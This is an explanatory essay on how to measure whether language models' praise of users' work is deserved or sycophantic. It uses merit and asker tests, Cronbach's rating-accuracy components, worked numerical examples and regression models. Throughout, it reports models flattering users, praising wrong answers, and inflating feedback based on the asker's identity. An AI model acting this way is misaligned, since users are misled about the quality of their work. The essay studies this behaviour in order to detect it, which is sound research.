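# Separating accuracy from positivity bias in language model assessments of users

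## What makes praise truthful or sycophantic

When people ask language models for an opinion on their essays, code and business plans, the response is often kind. Some of this praise is deserved, but researchers call it sycophancy when it pleases the user at the expense of an honest assessment. Telling the two apart is a measurement problem. Psychologists who study how people judge one another have long faced a similar one, since they must separate the merits of the person being judged from the habits of the judge.

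If a student submits a weak essay, with a vague thesis and a fourth paragraph that contradicts the second, and a model calls it "thoughtful and well argued", there are three possible explanations. The model may have misjudged the essay, for example by missing the contradiction, in which case it would overrate the same text whoever sent it. It may praise everything, in which case the compliment carries no information about this essay. Or it may have praised the essay because its author was the one asking. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a shallow one-line defence of the morality of being a physician, supposedly from a therapist, and the model called it "thoughtful and well-reasoned". That reply alone doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct.

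The way developers train language models gives some reason to suspect that their praise is sycophantic. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a reward model that predicts those preferences, and then adjust the language model toward answers with a high predicted reward. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases sycophancy. Let g be 1 when a response endorses a user's false belief and 0 otherwise, let r be the learned reward, and let β be the strength of the optimisation. For small β, the rate of endorsing responses changes by about β·Cov(g, r), so it rises whenever they earn more reward on average than correcting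 ones. Training seems to have had a similar effect in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably helped make the model more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release.

Ordinary preference data favours validating answers less strongly than this account suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded three public datasets of human choices. In one, the preferred answer was more validating than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less validating 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and the preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right. Strong optimisation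 could still enlarge a modest gap. These studies of preference data also mostly measured agreement, which leaves open whether people reward undeserved praise of their own essays.

### Praise, agreement and validation

English dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise of powerful people for the flatterer's own gain, according to entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026). Research on language models has mostly dropped motive from the definition. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, because researchers usually cannot observe intent. Sharma and colleagues used the word for a tendency to match the user's beliefs rather than the truth. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) widened the definition to excessive protection of the user's "face",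 the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to maintain around others.

Sycophantic praise is praise beyond what is warranted, given because it pleases the user. Here "because" means that the praise depends on who is asking, which an experiment can detect by varying who asks. The model need not have anything like a desire to please.

Praise is a positive evaluation of the user or their work, such as "that is a strong argument" or "you are a gifted writer". It is narrower than kindness and differs from both agreement and emotional validation. Agreement means adopting the user's position. Emotional validation means acknowledging or endorsing a feeling, as in "I understand why you feel that way", which evaluates nothing. A model can tell a student that their thesis is false but their prose is brilliant, or accept the thesis without giving a compliment.

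In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this separation. In their running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model can correctly answer that nothing proves intent and still fail if it then calls the complaint proof of exceptional leadership. They score the acknowledgement of feelings separately, because otherwise a model that started responding coldly would appear to have improved.

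Ordinary readers make a similar distinction. In three studies, Rehani and colleagues had 877 people read conversations with a chatbot and rate its behaviour. The item about excessive flattery grouped with items about eagerness to please, in a factor the researchers named obsequiousness. Support for the user's viewpoint fell into a separate factor, uncritical agreement, and enthusiasm into a third. The factors correlated at between 0.27 and 0.62, so they are related but not interchangeable. The researchers dropped the items on whether the chatbot seemed sincere because the results were too erratic, even though insincerity is central to the dictionary definitions.

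*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as separable behaviours inside the models too. However, its category of praise covers any exaggerated compliment to the user, deserved or not, so separating praise from agreement doesn't show whether the praise is merited.

### How researchers use the word

To learn whether specialists mean the same thing by sycophancy, Ye and colleagues first reviewed 70 papers. They sorted the behaviours in them by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone and omission. Forty-four papers dealt with open agreement with checkable false claims, but only 12 dealt with open praise of the user's abilities, character or work. A model's ranking can depend on which behaviour a benchmark measures. SycEval, which measures whether models give in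 to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, by Cheng and colleagues, ranks it as the least.

They then surveyed 106 researchers who had each written at least one paper on sycophancy or a related topic. Each rated 24 descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Giving up a correct answer under pushback had the highest mean rating, 2.13. "Unwarranted praise directed at the user" came fourth, at 1.74. Its standard deviation was 1.35, so some of the experts must have rated it neutral or below.

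The experts disagreed about whether implicit behaviour is sycophantic. Omitting feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored 0.39, with a standard deviation of 1.67. Among behaviours directed at the person, explicit ones averaged 1.15 and implicit ones 0.14, but for behaviours directed at the user's position, it made almost no difference whether they were explicit or implicit. Most of the experts would therefore call a model sycophantic if it complimented the weak essay extravagantly. A model that only failed to mention the contradiction in the fourth paragraph would be a borderline case, although it may leave the student no better informed than the compliments would.

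How consistent were the experts? The reliability of the average rating was 0.960, but that of a single expert was 0.184, on a scale where 1 means that the ratings reflect only differences between the behaviours. Both figures describe the same data. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

and with r = 0.184 and k = 106 this gives 19.50 / 20.32, or 0.96. A large crowd yields a stable ranking even when its members disagree badly. Some of the disagreement was plain severity: researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and related fields rated behaviours as more sycophantic across the board than their colleagues did.

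The survey item also contains the word "unwarranted". The experts largely accepted that undeserved praise is sycophantic, but they did not have to make the harder decision of which praise is undeserved. Vennemeyer and colleagues had two members of their team label 1,000 model replies for excessive praise, and the two agreed at a Cohen's kappa of 0.742, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of teaching experience and given no special instructions, agreed with each other at 0.581 and with the researchers at 0.454 on average.

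### Two tests

Two tests of a rater largely separate truthful praise from sycophantic praise. A rater should praise better work more when the same person asks (the merit test), and should assess the same work the same way no matter who asks (the asker test).

Suppose three essays deserve 3, 4 and 6 points out of 10. The four invented raters below all give the weakest essay a 7 when its author asks, so we can't tell the raters apart from that reply alone.

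| Rater | Scores when the author asks | Scores when a stranger asks | Merit test | Asker test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken about one essay | 7, 4, 6 | 7, 4, 6 | fails | passes |
| Same score for everything | 7, 7, 7 | 7, 7, 7 | fails | passes |
| Generous to everyone | 7, 8, 10 | 7, 8, 10 | passes | passes |
| Generous to authors | 7, 8, 10 | 3, 4, 6 | passes | fails |

A rater that gives everything the same score is impartial, but its scores are useless. Some models come close to this in how they give compliments. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) reports general praise in all 35 pieces of model feedback it analysed, and *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) describes a model that wrote "Good work" to statistics students whose answers were not correct. A rater that is generous only to authors has the opposite fault.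 It ranks the essays correctly and responds to differences in merit, but adds four points when the author is the one asking. A rater that adds four points for everyone is impartial and responds to merit, but it still overpraises, so the average score needs a separate check. One of the psychologist Lee Cronbach's four components of rating accuracy covers this kind of error.

Failing either test does not show why a model failed. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with equal sycophancy scores may fail for entirely different reasons. A model can fail the asker test in particular for reasons other than flattery. In *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), models gave more praise and less constructive criticism for the same essays when the prompt identified the student as, for instance, Black, female or learning-disabled. That is a clear failure of the asker test, but it looks more like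 stereotyping than an attempt to please. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models judging literary passages chose AI-written text 25.8 percentage points more often when it was labeled as human-written instead of AI-written, although no author was in the conversation to please.

One reasonable objection to the asker test is that a five-year-old who gets a sum right deserves more encouragement than an engineer who gets the same sum right. Vennemeyer and colleagues accordingly let warranted praise depend on the user's expected ability. The objection is much stronger for encouragement than for assessment, because "well done" can reasonably vary with the person but "this argument is sound" should not. A study therefore has to state whether it measures encouragement or assessment.

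### Where true scores come from

The merit test requires some measure of what the work deserves. In rating research, the *rater* is whoever gives the assessment, here usually a language model. A *dimension* is one aspect of the work, such as grammar, argument or evidence. The *true score* is the best available measure of the work's merit, on one dimension or overall. Despite its name, this score can be wrong, whatever its source.

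Checked answers are the firmest basis for judging whether praise is truthful. For school arithmetic and for multiple-choice questions in chemistry and economics, Vennemeyer and colleagues scored correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0. An answer key can contain errors, but the more common problem is that it records only whether the final answer is correct. A lucky guess gets the same 1 as a careful derivation, and a nearly complete solution with a slip in the last line gets the same 0 as nonsense. Praise for the reasoning in that nearly complete solution would be accurate, but scoring by the key would count it as false.

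Essays have no answer key, so researchers turn to rubrics, which list features and assign points to them. Vennemeyer and colleagues took their scores for moral reasoning from one. A rubric makes the standard explicit, but somebody chose the features and their weights, and an original essay may earn little for strengths that the rubric leaves out. According to *SEFORA* (2026), a collection of student essays with instructors' comments, the quality of writing feedback depends on many interacting dimensions, which raters and settings weight differently. The same is presumably true of essays, so two honest raters can agree on every dimension and still disagree on the total.

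Expert panels use judgment instead of the list, and averaging their ratings removes some of the disagreement. By the formula above, a panel of three would reach a reliability of only 0.40 if essay raters agreed as poorly as the sycophancy experts did, but 0.82 if single-rater reliability were 0.6. Averaging does not remove errors that the whole panel shares. If every member is a point too harsh, a perfectly accurate model will look a point too generous.

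Judges can also err because of what they see and what they expect. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), judges accepted only 88% of human-written comments on student essays as accurate and helpful. The researchers reviewed the 448 rejected comments by hand and found that some were worthless, but others were legitimate, terse corrections or pointed to contradictions that the judges couldn't see because they had only an excerpt of the essay. The judges had also penalised praise with a personal purpose, such as "I love that you stay in contact with the library". Such a remark is hardly an estimate of the essay's quality, and counting it as a false one would mean mistaking friendliness for flattery.

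For personal conflicts, where experts are scarce, Cheng and colleagues used votes from a Reddit forum whose members decide who was in the wrong, which they call a pragmatic baseline. A model that sides with a poster the forum condemned may be flattering the poster, or may simply apply different norms. To distinguish the two, they presented 1,591 conflicts to the models from both sides. In 48% of conflicts, averaged over the models, the model cleared each party when that party was asking, which no consistent set of norms would produce.

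The same method works for beliefs. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim moves with the stance implied in the user's prompt. Among flagship models in mid-2026, conversational scores ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Such tests compare a model's answers to one user with its answers to another, so errors in the true scores cannot distort the results. In the merit test, however, any faults in the answer key, rubric or panel carry over to the conclusions about whether praise is deserved.

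## Cronbach's four components of rating accuracy

Adding up how far a model's ratings fall from the true scores can mislead, because two raters with the same total error can make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a writer has four drafts that deserve 4, 5, 6 and 7 points out of 10. One rater gives them 6, 7, 4 and 5, and another gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. Both miss every draft by two points, so their total errors are equal. The first rater gets the average right but scores the two weaker drafts above the two stronger ones. The second is too generous but ranks all four correctly, so it is more useful to the writer in choosing which draft to submit.

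The standard method for splitting such totals into components comes from Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that he turned into a journal article in 1955. Psychologists at the time measured "empathy" by asking a judge to fill in a questionnaire as another person would, then comparing the answers with that person's own. Cronbach objected that a close match can have several unrelated causes. For instance, Chowdry and Newcomb had found that group leaders were better than other members at estimating what percentage of the group would agree with various statements. The leaders may have understood the members better, or they may just have picked percentages from the right part of the scale. The same doubt applies to a model whose praise is usually deserved, because it could achieve this by habitually giving an amount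 of praise that suits the typical essay, without understanding the individual essays.

### Splitting the error

Suppose a model rates the essays of several users on several dimensions, and each essay has a true score on each dimension. For user u and dimension d, both numbers split into four parts:

rating = Y + a(u) + b(d) + c(u, d)

true score = X + α(u) + β(d) + γ(u, d)

Y and X are the grand means, taken over all users and dimensions. The user effects, a(u) and α(u), give the distance of one user's average from the grand mean. The dimension effects, b(d) and β(d), do the same for one dimension's average. The remainders, c(u, d) and γ(u, d), are called interactions, and they show where a user does better or worse than their overall level and the usual pattern across dimensions would lead one to expect. The mean squared error of the ratings is then

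(Y − X)² + mean of [a(u) − α(u)]² + mean of [b(d) − β(d)]² + mean of [c(u, d) − γ(u, d)]².

The decomposition is exact because each set of effects averages to zero and the cross-products cancel. This formula averages over the dimensions, whereas Cronbach summed over them, so his figures are these multiplied by the number of dimensions. He called the four terms elevation, differential elevation, stereotype accuracy and differential accuracy. The last two names are confusing because all four terms measure error, so a perfect rater scores zero on each.

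Elevation is the gap between the rater's overall average and the average true score. Squaring the gap hides its direction, so a rater three points too harsh gets the same 9 as a rater three points too kind, and a study of praise has to report the sign as well. Cronbach thought that elevation partly reflects whether a rater understands the words on the scale as other people do, and he advised researchers to measure it separately or leave it out. A study of praise has to include it because it captures a habit of overpraising everyone. Cronbach's doubt still applies, because when a model gives an 8 where experts give a 5, its 8 may mean roughly the same as their 5, though the student who receives the 8 can't know that.

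Differential elevation measures how well the rater tells whose work is better overall, so it comes closest to the merit test. Cronbach wrote that researchers should ignore this component on questionnaires where a person's average answer reflects only a habit of ticking high or low. He thought it could be very important when the averages express how desirable each person is overall. Essay scores fit the second case because a higher number always means better work.

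Stereotype accuracy measures how well the rater knows the typical profile across dimensions, for example that students' sentences tend to be cleaner than their arguments. "Stereotype" here refers to that typical profile, not to beliefs about social groups, so a model that gave Black students softer feedback, as in *Marked Pedagogies*, could still have perfect stereotype accuracy.

Differential accuracy measures how well the rater identifies each user's particular strengths and weaknesses, such as unusually good evidence or unusually poor grammar, after accounting for the user's overall level and the typical profile.

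Which component matters most depends on what the ratings are for. In *Performance Ratings*, a paper for the US Air Force, Dickinson (1986) matched the components to decisions about staff. An employer needs differential elevation to choose one person for promotion, stereotype accuracy to choose a training course for the whole group, and differential accuracy to give someone personal feedback. He called differential accuracy the most important of the four, and many researchers have agreed. With praise, the relevant component depends on the compliment. "This is one of the stronger essays" is about overall merit, which involves differential elevation, so a rater with excellent differential accuracy could still get it wrong. Differential accuracy matters for a compliment like "Your use of evidence stands out", which is about one user's particular strengths.

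### A worked example

In the invented example below, each cell gives the true score and then the model's rating, both out of 10.

| | Grammar | Argument | Evidence | User's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 7 / 10 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 8 | 7 / 9 |
| User B | 6 / 9 | 5 / 8 | 4 / 7 | 5 / 8 |
| User C | 5 / 8 | 3 / 7 | 1 / 6 | 3 / 7 |
| Dimension's average | 6 / 9 | 5 / 8 | 4 / 7 | 5 / 8 |

The nine errors are 3, 2, 1 for A, 3, 3, 3 for B and 3, 4, 5 for C. Their squares add up to 91, so the mean squared error is 91/9, or 10.11.

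The model's grand mean is 8 and the true grand mean is 5, so the elevation term is 3² = 9. Most of the error therefore comes from the model's ratings being too high on average.

The true user effects are +2, 0 and −2, since A averages 7, B 5 and C 3. The model's are +1, 0 and −1, so it ranks the three users correctly but puts them only half as far apart. Its effects differ from the true ones by −1, 0 and +1, and the mean square of these differences is 2/3, or about 0.67.

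The dimension effects are +1 for grammar, 0 for argument and −1 for evidence in both the true scores and the ratings. The model's ratings exactly match the true average differences between dimensions in these users' essays, so its stereotype accuracy term is 0.

The last component compares the true interactions with the model's. User A averages 7, and evidence scores are on average a point below users' averages, so A's expected evidence score is 6. The true score is 7, which makes the interaction +1. The interaction is −1 for A's grammar, +1 for C's grammar, −1 for C's evidence and 0 for the other five cells. The model's interactions are all 0 because it gives every user the same profile, with grammar a point above their average and evidence a point below. It is therefore off by 1 in four of the nine cells, so the mean squared difference is 4/9, or 0.44. The four components add up to 9 +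 0.67 + 0 + 0.44 = 10.11.

If A asked this model what to work on, the model would suggest the evidence, based on its scores, even though A's evidence is no weaker than the rest of the essay. The model would give anyone the same advice, although it looks specific to A.

The overall correlation between the nine ratings and the nine true scores is 0.89, which most people would call excellent. Two-thirds of the covariance comes from ranking the users correctly, one-third from matching the typical profile, and none from identifying any user's individual strengths.

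Two more invented raters, scoring the same three essays, illustrate how misleading a single number can be. The first never reads the essays and gives every essay the typical profile of 6, 5, 4. The second forms a correct overall impression of each essay and repeats it on every dimension, so A gets 7, 7, 7; B gets 5, 5, 5; and C gets 3, 3, 3. The second rater's scores are an extreme case of *halo*, the tendency of one overall impression to pull a rater's scores on separate dimensions together.

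| Rater | Elevation | Differential elevation | Stereotype accuracy | Differential accuracy | Total error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous model | 9.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 10.11 | 0.89 |
| Typical profile for everyone | 0.00 | 2.67 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 3.11 | 0.42 |
| One impression per essay | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 0.84 |

The rater that didn't read the essays has less than a third of the generous model's total error. Its correlation with the truth is 0.42, which could be mistaken for modest skill. The generous model has a higher correlation with the truth than the rater whose overall judgments are perfect.

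The decomposition can't replace the asker test, because elevation mixes general leniency with the *authorship effect*, the change in a rater's assessment of the same work when the user is identified as its author. Suppose one rater adds four points for everyone and another adds them only for authors. When the author is asking, both get an elevation term of 16 and perfect differential elevation. Running the asker test as well lets a researcher compare the components across its two conditions. If only elevation changes, the model is adding the same bonus for every author. If differential elevation also gets worse, the model is also less able to tell its users' good work from their bad work.

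### Spread and correlation

Each component after elevation splits again. Take the user effects, and let s be their standard deviation in the ratings, σ their standard deviation in the true scores and r the correlation between them. Then

differential elevation = s² + σ² − 2rsσ = (s − σ)² + 2sσ(1 − r).

The expression on the right separates two kinds of error. A rater can exaggerate or shrink the differences between users, which makes s differ from σ, or misjudge their relative positions, which lowers r. In the worked example σ is 1.633, s is 0.816 and r is 1, so the whole 0.67 comes from shrinking the differences. The model's *sensitivity to quality*, the rise in its rating for each extra point of true score, is 0.5. The social accuracy model, a regression method, estimates slopes of this kind directly. The same split works for the dimension effects and, one dimension at a time, for the interactions.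 The model's interactions have no spread, so their correlation is undefined.

Judge 8, one of eight judges in Cronbach's illustration, had the opposite fault. The judges were candidates for interviewing jobs at Cornell University, who interviewed one another and then predicted how each partner would answer questions about the conversation, such as how much at ease they had felt. Judge 8 predicted very well which items would get higher answers (a correlation of 0.92) but expected the item averages to vary far more than they did (a standard deviation of 0.76 against a true 0.44). The formula gives a squared error of about 0.16. With the same correlation and a smaller spread, the judge could have reduced it to 0.03.

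For a given correlation r between ratings and true scores, the error is lowest when the ratings have a standard deviation of s = rσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores. Only a perfect judge should therefore spread the ratings as widely as the true scores. Cronbach's example was a teacher estimating pupils' IQs, whose true standard deviation is 16. If the teacher's estimates correlate with the true IQs at 0.40 and also have a standard deviation of 16, the mean squared error is 307. Writing down the average for every pupil reduces the error to 256, and the best standard deviation, 6.4, reduces it to 215. Cronbach concluded that a teacher who can't judge pupils' individual patterns well should mostly use methods fitted to the typical pupil.

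That is sensible advice for teachers, but it creates a problem for anyone who selects or trains models by squared error. A model that judges quality poorly can lower its error by giving everyone nearly the same score, and a model that can't judge quality at all does best by giving everyone exactly the same score. Compressed ratings may therefore reflect sensible caution, though a human reader would suspect a reluctance to criticise. Shrinking all the differences between scores by the same proportion doesn't change the correlation, so a study of praise should report both the correlation and the spread. A high correlation with a small spread means that the model can tell good work from bad, but its ratings barely show users the difference.

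### What a panel of models adds

Cronbach's method compares one rater with the truth. If several models score the same essays, the social relations model, which the psychologist David Kenny developed for groups of people who judge one another, splits their ratings without using true scores:

rating = panel average + rater effect + target effect + relationship effect.

The rater effect is one model's leniency or severity compared with the rest of the panel. The target effect is how far the panel's average for one essay lies above or below its average for all essays. The relationship effect is what remains, such as when a model scores one essay higher than the other two effects would predict. If each model scores each essay only once, this remainder also contains random variation, and researchers need repeated ratings or several dimensions to separate the two. The design is one-directional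 because users don't rate the models, whereas in groups of people everyone is usually both rater and target.

Suppose that three models give A, B and C the overall scores below.

| | A | B | C | Rater effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | +2 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| Target effect | +1 | 0 | −1 | |

The panel average is 6. Model 1 is the generous model from the worked example, and its relationship effects are all zero, so its score of 9, for example, is 6 + 2 + 1. Model 2's scores are exactly the true ones, but it has relationship effects of +1 for A and −1 for C. Judged by the panel alone, Model 1 seems lenient but otherwise impartial, while Model 2 seems rather severe, soft on A and hard on C. Model 2 differs from the panel only because the other two models understate the differences between the essays.

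A panel can therefore show that one model rates more generously than its peers, or favours one user's essay more than they do, but not that the peers are right. If several developers trained their models on preferences that reward praise, the shared inflation would raise the panel average, and comparing the models couldn't reveal it. A shared bias toward polished prose would enter the target effects and look like merit. Adding human experts as raters gives the panel an outside reference. Many-facet Rasch models, which researchers also use to audit AI graders, estimate each rater's severity in a similar setting.

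Relationship effects measure how much a particular rater favors a particular target. Between people, they may well reflect friendship. A model's high score for one essay could come from its history with that user or from something in the text that it weights more than other models do. The panel's scores can't separate these causes unless the essay's author is varied, so a relationship effect alone doesn't establish flattery.

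### Studies of human raters

Psychologists who studied workplace appraisals adopted Cronbach's components to test whether supervisors recognise good performance. Like a teacher checking a model's grades, they needed a standard to compare the ratings with.

Borman (1979), in *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness*, built that standard by first setting how well eight recruiters and eight managers should perform on each of six or seven dimensions. He then had scripts written to match and videotaped actors performing them for five to nine minutes each. Fourteen experts studied the scripts before rating the tapes, and their mean ratings became the true scores. These agreed well with the intended levels, with a median correlation of 0.91 across dimensions, although one correlation was only 0.42. The experts also distinguished between dimensions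 far better than raters in comparable studies.

Then 146 students watched the tapes and rated the performers. Their accuracy, pooled over the two jobs, had a reliability of 0.46. The formula for averaging raters in the previous section implies a reliability of about 0.30 for a single job, so a student who judged the recruiters well was only somewhat more likely to judge the managers well. Personality, ability and background explained about 17% of the differences in accuracy. Accurate raters tended to be intelligent, attentive to detail and free of self-doubt. Borman had invited the 150 volunteers with the most unusual test profiles, which probably exaggerated these links compared with students in general.

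Borman called his measure differential accuracy, but he described it as the correlation between ratings and true scores on one dimension at a time, which differs from Cronbach's component of the same name. In the worked example, the true scores for evidence are 7, 4 and 1 and the model gives 8, 7 and 6, so the correlation is exactly 1, as it is for grammar and argument. The model therefore gets a perfect score on Borman's measure as he described it, even though it misses every individual strength and weakness, because the correlation also depends on how well a rater knows who is better overall. Anyone comparing studies of "differential accuracy" should check which version they used.

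In *Relationship between observational accuracy and accuracy in evaluating performance* (1982), Murphy, Garcia and colleagues measured all four components in 44 undergraduates who watched videotapes of four graduate students lecturing. The undergraduates estimated how often each lecturer did certain things and filled in an ordinary teaching evaluation. Those whose frequency estimates were accurate in elevation, differential elevation or differential accuracy tended to be accurate in the same respect when they evaluated the teaching. However, the different kinds of accuracy were independent of one another, and the researchers concluded that there is no general ability to observe or evaluate performance accurately. Similarly, according to Borman, Cline found in 1964 that a total error score correlated at only 0.25 with differential accuracy.

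These studies can't establish that language models resemble people in this respect. If they do, a model's success at ranking essays on a benchmark is little evidence that it can tell a student what is distinctive about their essay.

A follow-up comes closer to the pressure a model may face when it assesses the person it is talking to. People often rate more leniently when the ratings have consequences for the person rated. In *Effects of the purpose of rating on accuracy in observing teacher behavior*, Murphy, Kellam and colleagues (1984) had 45 undergraduates rate videotaped lectures. They told some that the ratings were for research only, and others that important decisions about the lecturers depended on them. The accuracy of the ratings did not differ between the groups, but the purpose did change how closely the accuracy of the students' observations was related to the accuracy of their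 evaluations. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on rating accuracy, and none of the students had to face the lecturer they were rating.

Dickinson reports that when Borman told raters to avoid leniency and halo, they did so but became no more accurate. They had learned what a proper set of ratings should look like without learning to judge the performances. Telling a model to "be more critical" could likewise lower its elevation and leave its differential elevation unchanged.

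### Objections and replies

The simplest objection to the components is that they are unreliable when there are few users. A rater who guesses has a one in six chance of putting three essays in the right order, and a one in 24 chance with four, the number of lecturers in the 1982 study. Cronbach had only eight judges, eight targets and eight items, and he warned against generalising from them. Still, his results suggest that differential accuracy can be consistent from item to item without reflecting a stable skill. Its reliability was 0.73, but when he split it, the spread had a reliability of 0.79 because some judges always exaggerated the differences between people. The correlation, which reflects insight, had a reliability of only 0.18. According to Borman, Crow and Hammond similarly found in 1957 that rating habits were consistent across situations, but that the reliability of what remained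 without them was almost zero.

A language model can rate thousands of essays, which makes part of this problem easy to solve, but more essays don't remove random error from all the components. Suppose that each rating, or each true score, contains independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. In a table of three users and three dimensions, this error adds an average of 0.11 to elevation, 0.22 each to differential elevation and stereotype accuracy, and 0.44 to differential accuracy. The last figure equals the whole differential accuracy term in the worked example. With three dimensions and very many users, the error adds almost nothing to elevation and stereotype accuracy, but it still adds about 0.33 to differential elevation and 0.67 to differential accuracy. Researchers have to estimate these amounts by having the model and the experts rate some essays more than once,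 and then subtract them.

A deeper problem is that the true score is often itself a rating, with whatever errors the expert panel shares. The decomposition helps because different errors by the panel affect different components. Uniform harshness distorts only elevation. If the panel undervalues evidence in every essay, the error affects stereotype accuracy and, unless the panel compensates elsewhere, elevation. The merit test is most at risk when the panel undervalues particular users, such as those who write in an unconventional style, because this distorts differential elevation itself. Borman's scripts offer a partial remedy, because he could check the experts' ratings against performance levels he had set beforehand. But some of his experts had written scripts or acted in the tapes, so the two standards were not fully independent.

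Youtz and Ilgen (1986) argue in *The Impact of Performance Consistency and Performance Level on Alternative Measures* that a rater can do well on Cronbach's components with only a general impression of each person, without remembering anything the person did. The single-impression rater in the table above fits this description, with perfect elevation and differential elevation and a total error of only 1.11. Youtz and Ilgen therefore tested whether their 37 raters could also identify specific behaviour by four videotaped secretaries, and found that the secretaries' performance affected rating accuracy and behaviour identification differently. They also cite a 1970 study by Gordon in which raters correctly identified 88% of desirable behaviours but only 73% of undesirable ones. A model with the same tendency would overpraise flawed essays even without a bias toward pleasing users. A researcher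 can check for this by asking the model for a score and also asking whether and where the essay contradicts itself.

Lee Jussim argues in *Chapter 12. Accuracy*, part of a book on social perception, that psychologists can study accuracy productively without Cronbach's components, and that a simple correlation already removes many of the artifacts that worried Cronbach. He agrees that the components are informative. In his example, a forecaster correctly predicts that the baseball player Mike Piazza will hit a home run, which is unimpressive if the forecaster predicts a home run for everybody. Jussim is right about research in general. If a study uses one overall score per essay, stereotype and differential accuracy don't arise, and the correlation and the two averages provide most of the information needed. With several dimensions, the same correlation can come from ranking users or from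 knowing the typical profile. A correlation also always ignores elevation, so a model that added four points to every essay's correct score would still have a perfect correlation.

Funder (1987) makes the broadest challenge in *Errors and Mistakes*. He distinguishes an error, a judgment of a laboratory stimulus that departs from the experimenter's standard, from a mistake, a wrong judgment about something in the real world. Two equal lines drawn between converging railway tracks look unequal, but the habit behind this illusion gives correct answers about real railway tracks. He makes the same case for social judgments. In a well-known experiment by Jones and Harris, people read essays in favour of Fidel Castro and inferred that the writers supported him, even though they knew the writers had not chosen which side to argue. Researchers usually treat this as a failure of reasoning. Funder replies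 that the experimenters gave people the essay and asked for the writer's opinion, and people normally assume that the information they are given is relevant to the question.

Tests of praise are open to the same challenge. When researchers present a one-line moral argument as a therapist's work, they create a combination that may be rare in real conversations, and a model's kind reply to it may not predict how the model treats a real therapist's work. Artificial tests are still good evidence that a model's assessment depends on something it should ignore, but they are weaker evidence of how often ordinary users receive undeserved praise.

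Funder thought that many psychologists had given up on studying accuracy after Cronbach's critique, although it didn't require them to. He proposed having people judge real targets, then checking whether their judgments agree with other judgments and whether they predict behaviour. People do fairly well on both tests. In two samples of Stanford students, pairs of acquaintances agreed significantly on 30 of 100 personality descriptions both times, and other researchers had used colleagues' ratings to predict the performance of naval officers and the sales of life insurance agents. Funder conceded that two judges can agree and both be wrong. This is a serious problem for language models, since models trained in similar ways may well share their mistakes.

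Predicting later outcomes is a harder test to pass by accident. A researcher could collect a model's assessments of code, grant applications or business plans, then check whether the code passes later tests and the applications win funding. These outcomes replace the true scores, and Cronbach's formula applies unchanged if they are on the same scale as the ratings. Outcomes are imperfect too, because a business plan that deserved the model's praise can still fail if a competitor got there first.

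## Regression models that estimate truth and positivity together

A model may give an essay a higher score both because the argument is good and because the user wrote it. Cronbach's components measure how far the scores are from the truth, but not how much each of these influences contributed. Regression can estimate each contribution by showing how much the score changes with one influence when the others stay the same.

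### The social accuracy model

The psychologist Jeremy Biesanz introduced the social accuracy model in 2010 for research on how people judge one another's personalities. The model uses profiles, which are one person's scores on many traits. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* (Borkenau and Leising, 2016) explains profiles with an invented man, Tim, who scores 5 for laziness, 7 for self-assurance and 7 for friendliness on scales from 0 to 9. The average person scores 3, 6 and 8. Subtracting the average profile from Tim's gives his distinctive profile of +2, +1 and −1, so he is lazier, more self-assured and less friendly than average.

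The subtraction matters because a judge can match Tim's raw scores without knowing him. Someone who has never met Tim and just describes the average person gets a correlation of 0.92 with his profile. A flatterer who writes 0 for laziness and 9 for the other two gets 1.00. But the flatterer's scores correlate at −0.76 with Tim's distinctive profile, because the flatterer understates the laziness that sets Tim apart.

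Biesanz's model puts both profiles into one regression. For a language model that rates essays, the equation is

rating = level + n·(average profile) + δ·(distinctive profile) + error.

The average profile is the mean true score on each dimension, minus the mean over all dimensions. The distinctive profile is the user's true score on each dimension, minus the mean true score for that dimension. The slope n, called normative accuracy, measures how closely the ratings follow the typical pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The slope δ, called distinctive accuracy, measures how closely they follow the ways this user's work departs from that pattern. If both slopes are 1, the ratings reproduce the true scores apart from the level and random error.

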